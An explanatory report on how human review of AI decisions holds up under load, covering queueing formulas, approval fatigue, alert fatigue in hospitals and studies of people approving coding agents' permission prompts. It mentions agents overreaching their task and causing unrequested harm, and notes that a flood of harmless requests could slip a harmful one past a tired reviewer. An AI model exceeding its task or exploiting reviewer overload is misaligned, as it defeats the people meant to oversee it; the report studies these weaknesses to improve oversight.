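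The study that describes MASAI's scoring rule also compared two versions of a mammography model. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. The newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second at 44.5%. Some interval cancers grow only after the mammogram, so no screen could have flagged them. But the payments office could still overestimate how well its screen works if it tested it only on errors that reviewers had already found, so it should also include errors from random audits.

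### When there are more cases than reviewers

The escalation rule assumes that the office can review every case that is worth the cost of a review. If it can't, it has to rank the cases by how much a review is expected to save and have reviewers start at the top, which is called capacity-limited deferral. The threshold is then the chance of error, or the expected loss, of the last case they have the capacity to review.

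A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustMRI used this approach to allocate breast MRI scans, which find cancers that mammograms miss but require scarce staff and expensive equipment. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how the researchers invited women who had a clear mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%. They then randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either an MRI scan or no MRI scan. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate of "early detection failure" among women who had the scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not.

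This suggests that giving extra scans to the women the AI system selected was worthwhile. It does not show how many cancers there were among women who scored below the cut-off, because the trial did not offer them the scans.

In the payments office, a single reviewer can examine 160 of the 585 flagged payments a day. If the reviewer chose these at random, they would contain about 25 errors, of which the reviewer would catch 20, compared with 1.28 when choosing at random from all payments. Ranking the flagged payments should improve on that. But reviewing the remaining 425 would save about 60 dollars per payment on average and cost 2 dollars each, so the office would do better to hire more reviewers than to raise its threshold.

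A fixed daily number of reviews also doesn't adjust to the number of errors. On a day with few errors, the reviewer may spend hours on payments that are almost certainly correct. If a software fault triples the errors, the reviewer still examines 160 payments, and the office must either hold the rest or send them unreviewed.

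## Waiting time and the limit on volume

The screen in the payments office flags 585 payments a day, which take 29.25 hours to review at three minutes each. Four reviewers on eight-hour shifts have 32 hours, enough to finish the work. But flagged payments will wait in a queue for an average of seven minutes, and a modest rise in their number would make the queue grow without limit.

How busy the reviewers are depends on how fast cases arrive and how fast people deal with them. Flagged cases arrive at a rate *λ*, here 585 ÷ 8, or 73.1 an hour. One reviewer completes *μ* cases an hour, here 20. With *m* reviewers, utilisation is

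*ρ* = *λ* ÷ (*m* × *μ*)

which for four reviewers is 73.1 ÷ 80, or 91%.

### Why a queue forms before the reviewers run out of time

If a flagged payment arrived exactly every 49 seconds and each review took exactly three minutes, four reviewers would never keep a payment waiting. But real payments arrive unevenly. Ten may come in five minutes and none in the next five. Some reviewers are then idle, and they can't save that time for the next rush. The higher the utilisation, the less spare time reviewers have to clear a backlog, so the next rush is more likely to arrive before they have cleared the last one.

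For a single reviewer, with random arrivals and review times that vary widely, the mean wait is

*ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) × average review time

With three-minute reviews, the wait is 3 minutes at 50% utilisation, 12 at 80%, 27 at 90% and 57 at 95%. If a manager sees that a reviewer is idle for a tenth of the day and fills half of that time with more work, the wait more than doubles.

Little's law connects the wait to the length of the queue. If *N* is the average number of cases waiting and *W* is the average wait, then

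*N* = *λ* × *W*

The law holds whatever the pattern of arrivals, as long as the queue isn't growing over the long run. It is useful because counting the cases in a queue is easier than timing every case. If the office's queue contains 37 cases on average and 73.1 arrive each hour, the average wait is about half an hour.

### The wait with several reviewers

The usual formula for several reviewers sharing one queue is Erlang C, named after Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied calls at the Copenhagen telephone exchange. It assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. With a three-minute average, about one review in 20 would take more than nine minutes.

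The formula uses the offered load, *a* = *λ* ÷ *μ*, which is the average number of reviewers at work. Here it is 3.66. The probability that a new case has to wait is

*P* = *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

where

*A* = 1 + *a* + *a*² ÷ 2! + … + *a*ᵐ⁻¹ ÷ (*m* − 1)!

*B* = (*a*ᵐ ÷ *m*!) ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

and *m*! means 1 × 2 × … × *m*. *A* represents the situations in which at least one reviewer is free, and *B* those in which all are busy. The mean wait, counting cases that don't wait at all, is

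*W* = *P* ÷ (*m* × *μ* − *λ*)

With four reviewers, *A* is 19.5 and *B* is 86.6, so 82% of flagged cases wait. The reviewers can complete 80 cases an hour and 73.1 arrive, which leaves a margin of 6.9. The mean wait is 0.816 ÷ 6.875 hours, or 7.1 minutes. By Little's law, between eight and nine cases are waiting on average. A fifth reviewer raises the margin to 26.9 cases an hour and cuts the mean wait to just under a minute.

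| Flagged cases a day | Utilisation of four reviewers | Mean wait with four | Mean wait with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 63% | 0.6 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| 500 | 78% | 1.9 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| 585 | 91% | 7.1 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| 620 | 97% | 22 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 684 | 107% | Grows without limit | 2.8 minutes |

In the last row, the screen flags 6% of correct payments instead of 5%. Reviewers then receive 684 cases a day, made up of 594 false alarms and the same 90 errors. Four reviewers can complete at most 640, so the backlog grows by an average of at least 44 cases a day and reaches at least 220 by the end of a five-day week. A 10% rise in the number of payments would also give them more cases than they can complete, even if the screen still flagged only 5% of correct payments.

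Cases wait much less when reviewers share one queue. If the office gave each of the four reviewers a separate queue with a quarter of the cases, utilisation would still be 91%, but the mean wait would rise from seven minutes to 32, because some reviewers would be idle while others had cases waiting. Waymo's common pool of remote assistants avoids this problem.

The seven-minute wait is an estimate of the long-run average. A queue this close to capacity takes hours to build up, so an office that starts each morning with no backlog would have somewhat shorter waits. Review times that vary less would also shorten the wait. A half-hour lunch break for each reviewer would lengthen it, because available reviewer time would fall to 30 hours and utilisation would rise to 97.5%.

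### The same queue under each model

Approval delays all 585 flagged payments, including 495 correct ones, by an average of ten minutes, seven in the queue and three under review. A delay of ten minutes, or even a day, is harmless for an invoice due at the end of the month. The same delay could be serious for a hospital appointment or a card payment at a till. With 684 cases a day, the held payments would eventually miss their due dates.

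Under monitoring, no payment is late, but the time in the queue uses up the recall window. The share of cases that wait longer than a time *t* is

*P* × e^(−(*m* × *μ* − *λ*) × *t*)

With four reviewers, 2.6% of flagged cases, or about 15 a day, wait more than the full 30 minutes. In practice the deadline is 25 minutes to leave time for the review and the reversal. About 4.7% of cases, or 27 a day, wait longer than that, and around four of these are errors. With five reviewers, fewer than one case in 100,000 waits that long.

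These figures assume that someone else does the reversals. If the reviewers do them, the 72 errors they catch take another 2.4 hours a day, and utilisation rises to 99% with four reviewers and 79% with five. An office that monitors its payments would therefore need the fifth reviewer, while one that approves them could probably manage with four.

The order in which reviewers take cases also matters under monitoring. If they always take the oldest first, they will spend time on payments they can no longer recall while newer ones pass the deadline. In the overloaded office, a payment flagged on the second morning would wait more than half an hour, so the reviewers would usually be too late to recall it. If they instead set aside any case that had waited 25 minutes and left it for an audit, the share missing the deadline would fall from 4.7% to 0.4% at 585 cases a day. At 684 a day, about 7%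 would miss it.

A backlog of audits delays only the discovery of errors. The recall window has closed before the audit begins, so waiting a few more minutes doesn't make a payment harder to recover. But when errors share a cause, delay allows more of them to occur. If one fault makes the system pay 30 invoices in duplicate every day, each extra day before an auditor reaches one of them adds 30 wrong payments.

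An office can also choose how much to audit. If its auditors fall behind, it can draw a smaller sample and accept a less precise estimate of the error rate. Because audits can wait, they are a good use of the idle time that approval and monitoring need. Five reviewers who only approve flagged payments have 10.75 free hours a day between them, enough to audit up to 215 cases if they stop as soon as a flagged payment arrives.

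### When a review comes too late to count

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design for controlling AI agents while they run, in which a router sends certain actions to a person. To test whether human oversight exists, Besanson calculates the expected wait with the Erlang C formula and compares it with the recall window, the time within which somebody can still easily undo the action. If the wait is longer, the escalation is "structurally too slow", even if a person eventually looks at every case. Besanson calls escalation with no time limit "deferred autonomy".

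A designer whose system fails the test has several options in SARC:

- Add reviewers.
- Change the rule for escalation. Besanson suggests escalating earlier, which helps if the case reaches the reviewer sooner. But a stricter rule also sends more cases, and Besanson notes that this lengthens the queue.
- Block that type of action outright, so that no review is necessary.
- Refuse any action that no reviewer has reached in time.

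Besanson concludes that if none of these is acceptable, the system cannot meet the substance of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

SARC requires the system to refuse unanswered actions in every case, because letting them through would remove the safeguard when reviewers are busiest. In Besanson's example, an agent placing an order of 50,000 euros or more must wait up to 600 seconds for a manager to answer, and the software denies the order if nobody does. With the same time limit and four reviewers, the payments office would refuse about 17 flagged payments a day without reading them, and roughly 14 of those payments would be correct. That is tolerable if the system can resubmit them later.

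The fallback suits approval better than monitoring, because a payment can't be refused once it has gone out. The office could automatically reverse flagged payments that nobody reviewed in time, but about 85% of those payments would be correct.

Comparing the window with the average wait is also too lenient. Four reviewers pass this test, with an average wait of seven minutes and a window of 30, but 27 cases a day still reach a reviewer too late to be reversed. A better test would limit the share of cases that miss the deadline.

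Besanson also points out that a designer can shorten the queue by giving the agent a summary of the rules. The agent then proposes fewer actions that break them, so fewer cases need human review. When the queue is nearly full, halving the number of escalations can help more than hiring more reviewers.

### When missed errors come back as work

Erlang C assumes a particular spread of review times. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which allows any spread but treats the whole team as one server. The mean wait is

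*W* = *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*) ÷ 2 × *s*

where *s* is the average time a task takes and *v* is the variance of that time divided by *s*². If every task takes equally long, *v* is 0. For the exponential distribution it is 1, which doubles the wait. Long tasks do disproportionate harm because everything behind them has to wait, so a team can become faster on average and still have a longer queue.

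Bartolucci and Vivo argue that AI assistance can have this effect. In their example, a person needs an hour to do a task by hand, with little variation (*v* = 0.10). With AI, the person spends half an hour checking a draft but misses an error in 15% of drafts. Each of these drafts later requires more than two hours of extra work. Including this rework, the average time per task falls to 51 minutes, while *v* rises to 1.25.

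If the team gets 0.5 tasks an hour, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the average wait is about five hours by hand and three with AI. The two waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. Above that rate, the manual team is so close to its limit that saving nine minutes a task shortens the wait more than the extra variation lengthens it. With a smaller saving, the waits would be equal at a higher rate. If AI saved only three minutes a task and *v* stayed at 1.25, that rate would be about 0.94 tasks an hour.

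The payments office has little time for rework. Its fresh reviewers miss 18 of the 90 errors that the screen flags. If only three of those came back each day as disputes, and each took the reviewers an hour to settle, the total workload would be 32.25 hours, just over what four people can supply. An office that leaves disputes to another department would not see this extra work in its own figures. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI looks artificially cheap when someone else does the rework.

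Their other result concerns how carefully people check. A minute spent on one draft delays every task behind it, so review costs more when the queue is long. In their model, the best policy is to check a draft only if its chance of error exceeds

cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

This is similar to the payments office's escalation rule, under which a 2-dollar review is worth its cost if the chance of error is above 0.5%. If each review also caused delays to other cases that cost 6 dollars, the threshold would be 2%.

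When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in a numerical example, the extra checking lengthened the queue and made reviewer time scarcer. The chance of error above which the reviewer would check a draft rose from about 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 30% chance of error would pass unread. Even a fully alert reviewer who wanted to minimise total cost would check less, and a tired one might do even worse.

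This is a mathematical argument, not a measurement of any workplace. The model assumes one team of interchangeable people and random arrivals. Waits are longer when arrivals come in bursts, as invoices do at the end of a month. The Kingman approximation, which Bartolucci and Vivo give for this case, replaces the 1 in (1 + *v*) with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. If that measure were 3 and *v* were 1, the wait would roughly double.

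### When the AI system becomes less reliable

An office needs more review when its AI system starts making more mistakes, for example because suppliers have changed their invoice format. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a queue in which the AI system's error rate rises from time to time. For each case, the software uses the length of the queue, the current reliability of the AI system and a risk score. It escalates the case if the expected loss from automating it is at least the cost of a review plus the cost of making the queue one case longer.

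As in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the threshold rises with the backlog, so people review fewer cases when they are busy. When reliability drops, each automated decision becomes riskier, which favours more review, but many more cases can also be expected, which favours saving the reviewers' time. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls if the added risk outweighs the added congestion, and they think this is typical where errors are very serious.

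They also derive a limit that applies at any threshold. The average number of cases that are too risky to automate must stay below the number reviewers can complete. The payments office, for example, might have to review 585 cases on a normal day and 1,000 on a day when the system is unreliable. If one day in five is unreliable, the average is 668 cases a day, but four reviewers can complete only 640. The office must then hire more reviewers, accept fewer payments or tolerate risks that it had ruled out.

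Wang and Rachev simulated a content moderation team with ten posts arriving each minute and five reviewers who could each handle 1.2 (they give the total as 7.5, though it should be 6):

| Policy | Total cost | Severe error rate | Average queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 40.85% | 0.22 |
| Adjusts to the queue | 27.00 | 4.65% | 5.78 |
| Adjusts to the queue and to reliability | 26.05 | 2.54% | 6.14 |

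Adjusting to reliability as well as the queue saved only another 3.5% of the cost but nearly halved the severe errors. The comparison with the fixed threshold is less convincing because that policy left reviewers with almost no queue, which suggests it escalated too little. A better fixed threshold might have narrowed the gap.

The model's assumptions also favor human oversight. Its reviewers never make mistakes or tire, and its software always has accurate information about the AI system's current reliability. The payments office would have to estimate that reliability from its random audits, which could take a day or more to detect a threefold rise in errors.

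### Growth that hiring cannot match

If a screen flags 5.85% of payments for review, one reviewer can cover about 2,700 payments a day instead of 160, although nobody looks at most of the payments. Only audit doesn't limit volume in this way, because the sample size it needs hardly depends on the total number of payments.

The limit returns if volume keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states that proper review requires volume times reviewer time per item not to exceed the reviewer time available. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and the office adds a fixed number of reviewers each year, the workload eventually exceeds their capacity. At 30% annual growth and with no further hiring, doubling the staff postpones that moment by 2.6 years. The payments office would exceed the capacity of its four reviewers after about four months, and that of eight reviewers after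 about three years.

Naito therefore favours limits on how much work people can submit. The argument is theoretical and uses assumed growth rates. It applies best where anyone can submit as much as they like, as with patent applications or court filings. The number of invoices depends partly on how much the payments office orders, so it is less likely to grow unchecked. AI agents are closer to Naito's case because adding another agent costs little.

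*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load per person in advance. When requests exceed it, the organisation must slow the system down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. To notice the problem early, the organisation should track how long requests have been waiting, how much time reviewers spend on each one and how many planted errors they catch. A manager who tracked only approvals per hour could mistake hurried reviews for extra capacity.

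### A company that tripled its output

The best field evidence comes from software development, where programmers submit code changes as "pull requests" that a colleague usually reviews before merging them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

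The company reached the goal after ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Review changed in several ways:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
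| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month while roughly doubling the number approved without comment. This is what one would expect if reviewers had no more time to give, but it does not prove that they stopped reading the code, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say.

The waiting times also resemble those of an overloaded queue. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this figure later fell. But among pull requests that received a comment from a human reviewer, it peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise in volume. According to He and colleagues, the company recovered its speed by sending fewer changes through substantive human review.

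They also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others between the first human review and the merge, after adjusting for author, month and size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) instead reports that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's. It suggests that agents may get smaller and better-defined tasks, which could explain the difference.

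Other companies seem to be reviewing less closely too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI and found that reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen for both human-written and AI-written changes. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of human-written ones. The typical gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

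So far, the data from He and colleagues do not show that less human review led to worse software. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the problems that people would have caught, or the people who approved changes silently had never caught many. The company may also have let the safest changes skip human review, in line with the queueing models.

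These measures would reveal a sudden collapse in quality but could miss a slower decline. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality once the company has changed who approves merges, and developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem with it. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain. In the payments office, a count of reversed payments would likewise leave out every duplicate that nobody had found.

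## How repeated requests wear down a reviewer's attention

Queueing formulas don't account for reviewers becoming less careful over the day. A reviewer who has already approved more than a hundred payments may barely look at the next one. This approval fatigue doesn't lengthen the queue and may shorten it, because a reviewer who stops reading gets through cases faster. Suppose the catch rate in the payments office falls steadily from 80% to 40% over the day. Reviewers then catch 54 of the day's 90 flagged errors instead of 72, and the 18 extra misses cost 9,000 dollars.

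### Four causes that look alike

At least four things can make a reviewer less careful:

| Cause | When scrutiny falls | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | After many prompts that look the same | A prompt that looks different |
| Low expectation of error | When almost every case is fine, even first thing in the morning | More errors among the cases |
| Tiredness | After hours of work, whatever the cases contain | Rest |
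| Time pressure | When the queue is long or a deadline is close | More time or more reviewers |

By late afternoon all four causes may affect the same reviewer, so a falling catch rate is not enough to identify the cause. The distinction matters because a break will help a tired reviewer but not one who has learned that the payments are always correct.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, programmers who approve request after request may be acting from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. The paper's survey could not determine how much each contributes. To separate the causes, researchers have to change one and hold the others steady, which surveys and usage records rarely allow.

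### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how carefully people check a coding agent's requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, but the command never ran.

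The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic tried auto mode's classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so sending those 116 to the testers as well would have stopped six more.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

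The testers' refusal rate fell steeply, but the decline explains little of their overall failure to stop commands. If they had kept refusing 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874. They were already approving most commands before 50 prompts could have worn them down. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work, but the experiment cannot show that.

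Anthropic published these results in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in people scoring low. The test setting may also have lowered the score. Testers had no code of their own to lose, and a command that deletes everything may not seem alarming in someone else's test environment. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual.

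The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall result. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, not the same people over time. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random or how long a session lasted. If hasty testers got through more prompts, those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Even with random timing, the experiment could not separate habituation, low expectation and tiredness, because all three grow with the number of prompts.

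Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the testers refused. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether the testers read the prompts but wanted more evidence before refusing, or did not read them at all.

The day after the announcement, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to hidden malicious instructions.

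### What users approve and what they reject

In Anthropic's usage data, which come from people doing real work, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they do not approve everything the agent proposes.

People may pay attention to plans and ignore commands, but the two percentages do not prove it. Most commands are routine and deserve approval. A plan gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because they prefer another approach. Plans probably also come up less often than commands, which would give users less chance to become habituated to them. A fair comparison would plant the same error in a plan and in a command, and count how many users noticed it in each.

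Many users have stopped answering some of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that users still see.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so the gap may partly reflect different users and tasks. The result is consistent with the experiment but does not show why people approved the harmful actions.

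### Drug warnings in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug that interacts badly with another, hospital software shows a warning, which the doctor can follow or override. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives override rates for such warnings of 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings, and the paper cites similar rates from most studies over the previous 20 years.

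Doctors can be right to override a warning. One medical centre's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would have overridden about 44 of the 48. A doctor who read every alert and one who read none could have the same override rate, much as a conscientious payments reviewer and an idle one both agree with the system about 99% of the time.

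Clinicians respond differently to more selective warnings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how their bodies process these drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of the 2,361 warnings (37%). The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, so there was no sign that clinicians as a group were growing used to the warnings.

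Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but only 37 of 949, or about 4%, for other patients. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would do so again. Whether or not they were right, clinicians who had stopped reading the warnings would not have produced so large a difference.

Few hospital studies set out to separate the causes of alert fatigue. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used health records to test two explanations: cognitive overload, from too much work and too many uninformative alerts, and desensitisation, from seeing the same alert repeatedly. This report calls the second habituation.

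*Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* summarises research linking both repetition and volume of alerts to lower acceptance. Acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit, and by 10% when the share of repeated alerts rose by 5%. If clinicians accepted 50% of single alerts, a 30% relative fall for each additional alert would reduce acceptance to 35% with two alerts and about 25% with three.

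These are patterns in records, so other explanations are possible. A doctor who had a good reason to dismiss an alert in March probably still has that reason in April, and would override the repeat even when fully attentive. Complicated patients also set off more alerts, and their doctors may have more reasons to make exceptions.

Most evidence about tiredness and time pressure comes from what staff report. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more than those who got fewer than ten. But wards with more alerts may also be busier, so the study cannot separate the effect of alerts from the effect of workload.

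Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* complained of time pressure and badly timed alerts. They quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart to do something else. Some felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. So if a hospital measured fatigue only by asking staff how tired the alerts made them, its best scores could come from staff who ignore the alerts.

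### Why people miss rare errors

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of low expectation because researchers control how often a target appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, although the targets were no harder to see. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

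*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) collects 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It describes miss rates rising from about 10% to 30% or 40% when targets become rare. The main explanation in this literature is that searchers need stronger evidence before they report a target, not that they become less able to tell targets from non-targets. Searchers may also stop looking sooner. A payments reviewer who expects no errors might read the invoice but never open the payment history, where the first payment for the office chairs appears.

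Experience does little to prevent this, since radiologists and airport security officers show the same pattern as beginners. Feedback can make it worse. In recent experiments with road hazards and images of blood cells, people's responses shifted markedly only when they learned after each case whether they had been right. An office that praised its reviewers for every correct approval might therefore make them less likely to query the next payment.

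Researchers disagree about whether a higher criterion explains most of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, urging reviewers to be more suspicious would not help much, because their minds are wandering when the error appears.

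Rarity could explain part of the low score in Anthropic's experiment, where only one dangerous command appeared in a whole session. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by contrast, half of the requests were unsafe, and reviewers who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the unsafe ones. The two figures come from different people judging different requests, so the gap of about 31 percentage points does not measure the effect of rarity.

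These experiments are another reason for the payments office to use a screen. A reviewer who sees only flagged payments encounters an error once every six or seven cases instead of once every hundred. That advantage shrinks as the AI system improves, because errors become rare among flagged payments too.

### When more review lets more danger through

If each request uses up some attention, an office that escalates too many cases could catch fewer errors in total. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation of one person who reviews a coding agent's actions. After *ℓ* reviews, the chance that this person recognises a dangerous action is

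*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before attention starts to fall. With *C* at 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review, to 50% at the 50th request and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan applied this curve to 125 actions, such as installing software or deleting files, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. An AI model or a set of fixed rules gave each one a risk score, and the simulation escalated every action above a threshold. Danger could get through because the screen let an action pass or because the worn-out reviewer approved it. Turan varied the threshold to find the rate of escalation at which the least danger got through:

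| Reviews before attention falls | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When only 64% of requests are sent to the reviewer, they answer 80 instead of 125. Some dangerous actions go unreviewed, but more of the other dangerous actions reach the reviewer while they are still paying attention.

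Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real reviewers, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The simulation shows that extra review can do harm if attention falls steeply enough, but it isn't evidence that attention does fall that way. If reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous actions no matter how many actions they had seen, escalating more actions would never let more dangerous ones through.

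The percentages also do not carry over to an ordinary workplace. By Turan's labels, about two thirds of the actions (83 of 125) were dangerous, compared with 1% of the payments. People may disagree about those labels, since three AI personas standing in for human reviewers agreed only moderately on what was risky.

The curve also doesn't account for rest breaks. Suppose four payments reviewers share the 585 flagged cases, about 146 each, and each can review 50 before their attention starts to fall. Under Turan's formula, they catch 58% of the errors on average. If a lunch break halfway through restored their attention completely, they would catch 92%. Whether people recover after a break, and how quickly, could matter more than the exact share of cases that an office escalates.

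Deliberate overload is also a risk, because someone could use a flood of harmless requests to get a harmful one approved.

### The claim that oversight erodes skill

Tired reviewers recover overnight. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi are worried about a slower decline that rest would not repair. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps:

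1. To judge an agent's actions, people need to know the task, follow what the agent has done so far and look for evidence against its answer.
2. People keep these abilities by using them. When an agent does the work, experts get less practice, and newcomers may never learn the job.
3. Less able reviewers find it harder to intervene, so they approve more and understand less of what they approve.
4. Developers may treat approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. Training could then favour work that is easy to skim and approve, which would weaken oversight further.

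The payments office could reach the fourth step even with good reviewers. If they catch 80% of the 90 flagged errors, they approve 18 wrong payments a day. A system that learned from their approvals would treat all 18 as correct.

The second step has the most support, and it extends Bainbridge's point about operators who lose practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research on automation, programmers' accounts of their own work and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But much of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people whose job is to check decisions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe the training loop in the fourth step as potential and do not measure it.

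Nicolas Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes research in which AI assistance that gave direct answers led people to rely on it more over time. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola also argues that productivity targets and scarce time push officials towards routine acceptance, partly because questioning the system is more burdensome than agreeing with it. This explanation is plausible, but the article gives no figures that would separate the effect of time pressure from that of habit.

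Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise partway through a plan. This is a good reason to expect agents to demand more mental effort than search engines, but it does not show that reviewers lose skill. An office could test this by planting comparable errors in reviewers' first month and again a year later, and having some reviewers keep processing payments by hand in between.

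### Testing the remedies

Sending fewer requests, the obvious remedy, brought no visible gain in the partial test that *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* allows. Some participants had to allow or deny all 18 actions, while others decided only on the ten that an AI model had escalated. Both groups judged the same seven overreaching actions, which made up a much larger share of the shorter set. People with 18 prompts approved 40.3% of these overreaching actions, and people with ten approved 46.1%.

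But nobody in that study answered more than 18 prompts, and the session took about 11 minutes. The results are little evidence about someone who answers hundreds of prompts a day. Some participants may also have thought the overreach was helpful, since at least 84% of every group approved a call to the airport that the task did not require.

Hospitals have longer experience with repeated alerts, but their measurements are weaker. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. Staff then accepted a larger share of the remaining alerts. This may not mean they were paying closer attention, because the share would also have risen if the redesign had mainly removed insignificant alerts.

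An office can also remove the need for some requests. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. For example, the payments office could let its system prepare payments to new suppliers but not send them. This restriction takes none of a reviewer's attention, but the office loses whatever the system could have done with the access.

Changing what a prompt shows has better evidence behind it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, and each person judged six safe and six unsafe requests:

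| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
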